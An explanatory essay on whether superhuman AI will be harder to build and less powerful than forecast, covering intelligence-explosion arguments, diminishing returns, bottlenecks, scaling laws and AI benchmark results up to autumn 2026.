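# Limits to superhuman intelligence: whether it will be harder to build and less powerful than expected

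## What do people expect of superhuman AI, and what do the doubters dispute?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts about it usually claim that AI will go far beyond human ability, and that this ability will then bring nearly unlimited results, such as cures for most diseases or control of the planet. Either claim could be wrong, and the objections to each are largely separate, although people often argue about the two as a single question.

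### The strong expectation

The first step goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected such a machine by 2000, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted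 in *The Singularity* (2010).

Researchers now call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This depends on an assumption that Chalmers identified and named the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the improvements from one machine to the next can shrink and eventually stop.

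The usual reference for the second step is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier short essay of the same title (Bostrom, 2009) described what such an intellect would do. He argued that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are unremarkable, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Without that limit, many theoretically possible technologies could follow quickly, from medical nanotechnology to self-replicating space probes. He added that a superintelligence would also be extremely good at strategy and persuasion. He did not claim to know when machines would reach human level, which might take decades or centuries, but he thought the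 step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker, taking only weeks or hours in one scenario.

The idea that AI could far surpass humans gets much of its intuitive force from a comparison with chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans but have never travelled to the moon on their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, use the comparison in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book on its dangers. They argue that if a qualitative gap could open between chimpanzees and people, another could open between people and machines. They accept that more computing hardware may not always yield a smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always yield more power, and that capabilities can plateau, but they deny that the plateau will lie close to the human range.

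The comparison between humans and chimpanzees holds even though humans are not better at everything. Noah Smith, an economics writer, points out in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and do better at game theory, yet don't run the planet. This single comparison between two species shows that a difference in intelligence can matter enormously, but not how much another difference of the same size would add.

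Good's scenario remains influential. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an event of this sort. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the current version into three claims: that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and that those systems will radically transform the world very soon after they arrive. He observes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A critic may therefore accept the direction and reject only the speed.

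### What "intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean

Intelligence here means success across many tasks. The idea has an exact form, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They score an agent π by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such tasks μ. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this score for a real system, but it is useful as a concept because it makes intelligence a matter of degree and allows two systems with the same average to have very different strengths.

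A common complaint is that intelligence is not one quantity, so it makes no sense to talk of machines having "more" of it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that size is not one quantity either. It may be unclear whether a long thin snake is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet is certainly bigger than both. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was cleverer than a tree shrew. Chalmers argued more formally that an intelligence explosion requires only a particular capacity, such as programming, that feeds its own growth, and other capacities that rise along with it, so the argument for one does not depend on a general quantity called intelligence.

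The tasks in the definition are cognitive ones, such as proving a theorem or planning an experiment. If they included ending cancer or winning a war, greater intelligence would mean greater results by definition, and there would be nothing to dispute in the second step. How much more an agent achieves in the world for a given gain in intelligence is a separate question, called the returns to intelligence.

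*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, offers working definitions of the familiar milestones on this scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The first AGI will be superhuman, meaning better than the best humans, at many of these tasks, because current models already are. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is not ASI because it is superhuman only at Go.

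The report sets a benchmark for the upper bar. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group's output would be roughly that of an entire research field or a large corporation. The benchmark limits the experts to 2010 technology because human ability grows with human tools. Without a cut-off, they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

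The gap in ability between a median human and a whole research field is wide. A system at expert level in every subject would fall somewhere in the middle, and Genewein and colleagues decline to name it. They also reject the more extreme half of the strong expectation. They write that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that it is not certain to be able to cure ageing or upload human brains. But they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems are counted.

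### Three doubts that people run together

Doubters dispute this picture in three different ways. Superintelligence may be hard to build. Intelligence may have a ceiling, a level of performance that no further intelligence can exceed. Or greater intelligence may achieve less than people expect. Sceptics tend to move between these doubts without distinguishing them, but a person can hold any one of them without the other two.

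An engineer might believe that each further gain in AI will require ten times as much computing power as the last, and that money and chips will run out long before any system meets DeepMind's standard. She has the first doubt, but she may still believe that no ceiling exists and that a superintelligence, if one were built, would cure most diseases in a decade.

The second doubt is that thought in general may resemble noughts and crosses, with the best humans already near the top. A child can learn to play the game perfectly, a perfect player is trivial to program, and no superintelligence could play it better. Someone who holds this view can still expect machines to reach that level soon and to change the world when they do. Smith came close to this position in July 2026. He thought individual minds might already be reaching the point of diminishing returns, but he still saw ways for machines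 to bring huge gains in productivity, most obviously if people build more data centres and run more machines.

The atomic bomb illustrates the third doubt. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a newspaper column, Mukunda (2026) recalls that the United States gathered many of its best physicists at Los Alamos. By the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation, the laboratory accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. The example suggests that even if machines soon become far cleverer than Oppenheimer, somebody will still have to build the plants. The column mixes this doubt with the first by also citing a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early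 1970s. That figure concerns the difficulty of making progress in research. It supports the first doubt when applied to AI research, and it would hold even if intelligence brought unlimited power.

Chalmers made similar distinctions in 2010. His list of possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion included limits in the space of possible intelligences, a failure to take off from the human starting point, and diminishing returns from one generation of machines to the next. He distinguished these from what he called correlation obstacles, where a machine might improve without end at programming but gain little ability to solve social problems or make peace. He knew of no decisive argument against any of these obstacles, though he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper bound. He considered a different kind of obstacle most likely, which was that people or machines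 might choose not to continue.

Separating these doubts matters because the same evidence can bear on one and not another. A year of rapid gains on difficult tests counts against the first doubt but doesn't affect the third, while a slow drug trial bears on the third but not the first.

The first doubt has many supporters. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that each further step in understanding natural intelligence requires more specialised knowledge. The philosopher David Thorstad holds that research ideas become harder to find, and that this undermines the growth an intelligence explosion needs. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a related argument, that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues against an imminent take-off.

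Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, and François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, have both raised the second doubt. Kelly sees no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, and Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. Katja Grace, who studies the long-run effects of AI, has raised the third, questioning whether being smarter would bring anything like overwhelming power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a version of both doubts. They think human performance is already near the limit at some important tasks, such as forecasting elections, and that power matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects.

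Yudkowsky and Soares reject all three doubts as reasons for comfort. So does the AI Futures Project, which wrote that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and that the resulting systems would make its critics' calculations moot. Neither group claims that intelligence has no limits, but both see no reason to place the limits near the human level. Most of the argument over the second doubt is about this point.

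### The puzzle of 2026

For decades the dispute was about machines that nobody had. In 2026 it acquired some facts, and they pointed in two directions at once.

AI had advanced in both mathematics and programming. In his July essay, Smith described an AI model that had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. He noted that Terence Tao, whom he considers the greatest living mathematician, had used AI to help him understand the solution. Mukunda recounts that in September OpenAI announced its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In programming, Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge.

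Smith found little change elsewhere. Employment had not been significantly disrupted, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. There were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years before, and people still drove to work and sat in front of a computer. Ruxandra Teslo, a science writer whom Smith quotes, called the world "weirdly unchanged". She had heard someone at a conference say that a person shown today's AI a few years earlier would have assumed economic growth would be much higher by now. The investor Clifford Sosin wrote that superintelligence had arrived and that most people had not noticed because it "turned out to be kind of incremental". As a test, he suggested spending an hour with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and then talking to one's ten smartest friends.

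They explain the puzzle differently, and their explanations match different doubts. Teslo blames bottlenecks in governance and other frictions, which is the third doubt. Sosin blames the limits of reasoning, arguing that people know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the space between them. In mathematics and code, that space is smooth and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner gains enormously. But most of what matters arises from complex systems, where even a better reasoner has to gather new facts. This argument is partly about a ceiling and partly about returns. Smith took the ceiling seriously as a hypothesis but didn't claim to know whether it exists.

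Software is a smaller, better-documented case of the same puzzle. In an autumn 2026 note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Teams ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether the people who use the software are better off. He expects the same in other fields, because people will give AI the work they can specify as tasks and keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He acknowledges that the software precedent doesn't guarantee this.

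The unchanged world of 2026 is weak evidence about what superintelligence would do, because by the definitions of Genewein and colleagues it has not arrived. Smith was willing to say that AGI or ASI, whatever one calls it, is "certainly here", but a system that beats experts at proofs and programs is still far from one that beats a whole research field at virtually everything. The lack of change is fairly good evidence that superhuman mathematics and very good coding do not transform an economy within months. Some believers in a fast take-off never predicted that they would. AI Futures expects the intelligence explosion to begin inside the AI companies, which face little regulation and adopt their own models at once, so its early stages would not affect the number of truck drivers.

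## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

An activity has diminishing returns when each equal addition to an input increases output by less than the one before. For example, the third bag of fertiliser on a field adds less wheat than the second. People often say that intelligence has diminishing returns without specifying the input and output. With AI, they could mean either of two pairs. In the first, developers put computing power, data and research into a system and get capability, such as skill at chess or programming. In the second, users apply that capability and get results, such as money or cured patients.

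Returns can diminish in two places. The returns to research are how much more capable AI becomes for a given increase in computing power, data, money or effort. The returns to intelligence are how much more AI achieves in the world for a given increase in capability, and estimating them requires separate evidence.

### Measuring the two links

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how much extra computing power improved performance in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Ten times the computing power made chess programs stronger by about 242 points of Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, and Go programs stronger by 246. It also made three-day weather forecasts a third of a degree more accurate and improved the match between predicted and real protein shapes by 6.7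 points out of 100. In all five fields, each equal improvement in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor. Going from 10 units to 100 therefore improved performance only as much as going from 1 unit to 10, although it took ten times as much additional computing power.

Returns diminish in chess because a program has to check many more positions for each further move it looks ahead. If each player has ten moves to choose from, each further move multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million.

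These figures are mostly correlations, and computing power was not the only input that improved. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. Research into better algorithms can therefore replace a lot of hardware.

Diminishing returns do not necessarily mean slow progress. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold, and their ratings rose steadily by about 38 points a year. Computing power grew fast enough to make up for the shrinking benefit of each addition. This growth could become too expensive to continue, which worries Thompson and colleagues now that chips are improving more slowly.

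These results don't show how much a third of a degree is worth. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather prediction is worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, but that is the value of all forecasts together, and the next third of a degree might add a lot or almost nothing. Their oil data are easier to connect to economic value. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that struck oil, and an onshore well costs between $4.9 million and $8.3 million to drill. But the easy wells run out, and at constant computing power the success rate fell by 14 points a year. At those rates, BP had to double its computing power roughly every year to keep its success rate constant.

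The two links can also behave in opposite ways. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that criticises arguments from diminishing returns, compares animal brains. A house mouse has 71 million neurons. A cat has 760 million, about eleven times as many, but seems nowhere near eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, or 113 times as many as a cat. Even if adding neurons brought steeply diminishing returns in intelligence, humans still came to dominate the planet. The example is impressionistic, since there is no agreed scale for the intelligence of mice and cats. There is none for machines either, which matters for the argument.

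### Why the verdict depends on the scale

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line. Chess strength therefore seemed to rise only with the logarithm of computing power.

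Felten then asked what would happen if designing better machines were like chess. Suppose that a machine's intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log(I)

A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as a machine with an intelligence of 1,000. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly like T × log(T), which is only slightly faster than linear growth, so Good's intelligence explosion would not occur. Felten did not claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible.

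The argument relies on Elo as the measure of output. Elo ratings have an exact meaning. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds in the stronger player's favour, E/(1 − E), are therefore 10^(d/400). Every 100 points multiplies these odds by about 1.8, whatever the starting point. A player who improves in steps of 200 points against an opponent who never improves would see this:

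| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score flattens out. All three columns describe the same games.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that this causes confusion well beyond chess. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The same improvement in chess programs can therefore be linear in Elo and exponential in the basic measure. Ord notes that overall measures of AI progress could likewise show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another.

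Readers had raised a similar objection with Felten within days. He replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo was the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for running tournaments, but much weaker reasons to expect a machine's ability to design other machines to follow the same curve.

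The choice of scale can determine whether Felten's equation predicts an intelligence explosion. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. The odds therefore grow as computing power raised to the power 0.6. Returns still diminish on this scale, since doubling the computing power raises the odds by only about half. But if we replace log(I) with I^0.6 in Felten's equation, intelligence grows like T^2.5, which is far faster than T × log(T), though still not an explosion. Squaring the odds would leave every player's rank unchanged but raise the exponent to 1.2, and with any exponent above 1 the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. The chess record fits all three versions equally well, so we can't use it to determine which one describes AI research.

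Some conclusions still hold when we change the scale. Ord shows that if we convert the whole equation consistently, exponential growth on one scale can become linear growth on another, but growth that reaches infinity in a finite time will do so on both, provided that neither scale has a maximum. Felten's equation never produces such growth, however we relabel its units. Only evidence from AI research can show whether his equation is the right one.

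Accuracy raises the same difficulty. A system that improves from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent correct on a single step gains 9 percentage points and then only 0.9, which looks like a clear case of diminishing returns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what this does to long tasks. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

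H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At the three accuracies, a system has a 50 percent chance of completing tasks of about 7, 69 and 693 steps. Each improvement in accuracy makes the task about ten times longer, even though the second improvement is only a tenth the size of the first. If employers pay for the length of task a system can finish, its accuracy on short questions greatly understates its progress.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the system never repairs a mistake. Real language models are less regular. Sinha and colleagues gave models a running total to keep and told them exactly what to add at each turn, so that no planning was necessary. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could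 see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness.

Ord adds a caution about measures of this kind. As accuracy on one type of task approaches 100 percent, the average time between failures goes to infinity, but the system may be no better at harder tasks.

A scale is less arbitrary when it measures something people want for its own sake. For example, nobody would judge a medical programme by the logarithm of the lives it saves. The returns to research depend heavily on how we choose to measure capability, but the returns to intelligence often come in units that people already care about. This is one reason to treat the two links separately.

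### Low ceilings, high ceilings and unknown ones

In his fourth post, also on Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten considered the value of AI rather than its capability. He assumed a fixed task, such as recognising faces, in which a right answer is worth more than a wrong one and the AI's error rate falls exponentially. As long as people make fewer errors than the AI, they keep the job and the AI adds no value. Once the AI makes fewer errors than people, its value rises sharply, then levels off as fewer errors remain to be eliminated.

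Suppose that people get 8 percent of cases wrong, that each error costs $100, and that the AI's error rate halves every year after it matches theirs. The first year's improvement saves $4 per case, the second year's saves $2 and the third year's saves $1. The technical progress is the same every year, but most of the benefit arrives soon after the AI passes human level. Felten accepted that the benefits would probably be somewhat larger than this, because a better answer to one problem can help with others and people may use a service more as it improves. His model suits a task that stays the same, and is less informative where success opens up new tasks.

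How far an AI can surpass humans at a task depends on how far the best possible performance is above human performance. In noughts and crosses, people can already play perfectly, so an AI can't do better. Chess also has a limit, because every position has a best possible move, but perfect play is well above the level of the best humans. In his third post, Felten estimated how far above by looking at how often players err. A player who errs on 1 percent of moves, in games of fifty moves, plays about half of all games perfectly. That player would score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, which by the Elo formula puts them within 200 points of perfect play. Using Ken Regan's research on how often the best programs err, Felten estimated that perfect play would have a rating of about 3,600. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history, peaked at 2,882.

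Felten predicted that the ratings of chess programs would level off within a few years. According to Thompson and colleagues, the best program had reached 3,547 by July 2021. That rating is close to the estimated ceiling but not above it, though the comparison is rough because ratings from different lists don't match exactly. The estimate is hard to test directly because computers have tabulated perfect play only for positions with seven pieces or fewer.

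Other activities, such as mathematics, have no known ceiling, though one may exist. Proving a theorem usually raises new questions, and nobody can say what a perfect score in mathematics would be. But any particular mathematics exam has a maximum score, so a system that answers every question correctly can't score higher even if its ability keeps growing.

### When a small advantage decides a contest

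Even when performance is levelling off, small improvements can matter a great deal in a competition. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several examples. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent gains a major advantage if it cuts its costs by 1 or 2 percent. An investor who beats the market by 1 percentage point a year can make a fortune.

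Small advantages also accumulate, so an advantage that looks modest in one decision can make victory almost certain over many. The essay compares Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 with a rating of 3,358, with Carlsen at his peak. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time, and Carlsen's chances would fall from roughly one in 17 in one game to one in 500 in the match. Real games between strong players often end in draws, so these figures are approximate, but the general point holds.

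This is a good reply to anyone who infers from flat scores that a smarter competitor would be harmless, but it doesn't show that intelligence has large returns in general. Winning a race by a larger margin doesn't increase the prize, and once Komodo wins 99.8 percent of matches, a better program has almost nothing left to gain against the same opponent. A bad enough starting position can also outweigh superior skill. Much of what people hope for from AI isn't a contest at all, and a slightly better theory of cancer doesn't cure more patients merely because it is better than a rival theory.

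### Bottlenecks

Returns to intelligence can diminish even when intelligence itself has no ceiling, because most jobs include steps that thinking does not speed up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the standard way to calculate this in 1967, for computers that speed up only part of a program. If a share p of a job goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

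1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project consists of nine weeks of analysis and one week of waiting for a laboratory, an AI that does the analysis ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster. Speeding up the analysis a hundred times makes the project 9.2 times faster, and speeding it up a thousand times makes it 9.9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster, because the laboratory work would still take a week. Any further gain would require shortening that week.

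The limit depends heavily on p. If the AI can speed up half of the work, the limit is a factor of 2, and if it can speed up 99 percent, the limit is a factor of 100. Two people who agree about how capable a machine will be can therefore differ by a factor of 50 in their estimates of its effect if they disagree about how much of the work consists of thinking.

The law also assumes that the job is fixed, as the computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988. People with faster computers usually take on larger problems instead of running the same program in less time. The research team might still spend ten weeks on its project, but do a hundred times as much analysis in nine of them. The gain could be enormous if the extra analysis helps the team choose a much better experiment, but there is no gain if the team would have run the same experiment anyway.

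*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole economies and calls the slow steps "weak links". Someone with a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up economic growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of these links.

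AI companies already run into such limits in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. By Amdahl's formula, AI could make a fixed job four times faster only by speeding up at least three quarters of it. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. In computer security, the bottleneck has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project,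 and defenders now struggle to patch them fast enough.

Jones points out that bottlenecks do not slow harm in the same way. A system needs every link in the chain to work, so an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering and nothing else might add little to economic growth but still allow a criminal to hack the financial system.

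## Does AI progress slow down near human level?

Language models, which produced most of the AI results of 2026, are first trained to predict text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included, so its ability might level off near theirs. This is the main reason to expect a slowdown at the human level in particular. Such a slowdown would make superintelligence hard to build even if intelligence had no upper limit.

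The supply of good text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion usable tokens of text, where a token is roughly three quarters of a word. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. Experts wrote only a small part of this text, and none of it comes from a mind better than the best humans.

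A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games by players rated 1,000 or below, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would choose is better than the typical player's own move. Averaging doesn't remove the mistakes that most players share, so the improvement is limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also pointed out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist writing a paper runs an experiment and copies down the result, but a model that predicts the paper has to work the result out.

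### Training without a human teacher

Developers now add training that doesn't copy people. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in successful attempts. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check answers easily and reliably, such as writing formal proofs or programs with tests. In self-play, a program competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

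Developers can also have a model generate solutions, discard the ones that fail a check, and train the next model on the rest. The check matters because models that learn from the unfiltered output of earlier models, generation after generation, lose the rarer features of human text and eventually produce nonsense, as Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a model's own activity, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage of human text relatively smoothly.

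Go allows a direct comparison between learning from people and learning from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and saw no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

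Chess programs took decades to cross the human range. Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 at the level of a weak club player, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov thirty years later. Go programs spent decades at amateur strength, but AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. Programs in both games kept improving past the level of human champions, and the best chess programs now have far higher ratings than Magnus Carlsen.

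These histories show that the human level is not itself a barrier to programs that learn from rules or search through moves. But they are a poor guide to how long AI will stay within the human range at law or management, because a game has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times at almost no cost. There is also a selection effect, because looking only at tasks where machines have overtaken people leaves out any task where machines got stuck.

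### Does the training add abilities or draw them out?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it might make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Researchers test this by giving both the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes the model more reliable, the original should catch up once it has enough attempts.

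In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with a single attempt at each problem, but solved fewer problems with hundreds of attempts. But in *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems, and it succeeded at some tasks where the original model failed at every attempt. Whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems therefore seems to depend on the length and variety of the training.

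The distinction also matters less on long tasks, because a model that can occasionally find each step may still have almost no chance of finding them all. Suppose that a proof needs 20 steps, and that the original model finds each one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its chance of completing the proof is 1 in 10^60. If training raises the probability of each step to 90 percent, the chance of a complete proof rises to 12 percent.

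### What each further gain costs

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers use more computing power. The usual form is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text and C is the computing power that goes into training. E is the irreducible error, the part that remains however well the model uses the available information. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls, and a is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a simpler version without E in 2020 and found an exponent of about 0.05. If we set the initial error at 1, their exponent gives:

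| Computing power | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 11 percent, so halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. Toby Ord highlighted this poor return in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). But as with accuracy on single steps, a small reduction in error can accompany a large improvement on useful tasks.

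Developers have kept up with these costs by using more computing power and better algorithms every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) about tenfold a year.

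Spending cannot grow at that rate for long, since 2.5 times a year for another decade would multiply it by more than 9,000. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. With Kaplan's exponent, the error would then fall by about 7 percent a year instead of 11. Progress on this measure would slow by roughly a third, as long as AI research kept finding better algorithms at the same rate.

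Developers can also improve results by using more inference, the computation a finished model does to answer each question. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared this with reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference improved results about as much as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. But training is a one-time cost, while inference costs money every time the model answers. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

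Costs fall quickly once a system exists. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Even if the cost of computing fell only fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The high cost of the best results may therefore delay their widespread use by some years without preventing it.

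### The record up to autumn 2026

None of the main measures of AI progress shows a slowdown near human level. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number. The leading score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose about 9 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the last. Like Elo, the index has no natural unit. Because effective compute grew about tenfold a year, the rise is also consistent with sharply diminishing returns to computing power.

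Progress in mathematics was faster still. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. Between the two results, Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These corrections cannot account for a gap of more than 90 points. Epoch has declared Tier 4 saturated, so the test can't measure further progress.

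ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. These scores used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 percent on another harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed, but only its 62.7 percent score can be fairly compared with other models' scores.

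The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR rated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few long tasks. Its measurements therefore can't show whether the trend continued through the summer.

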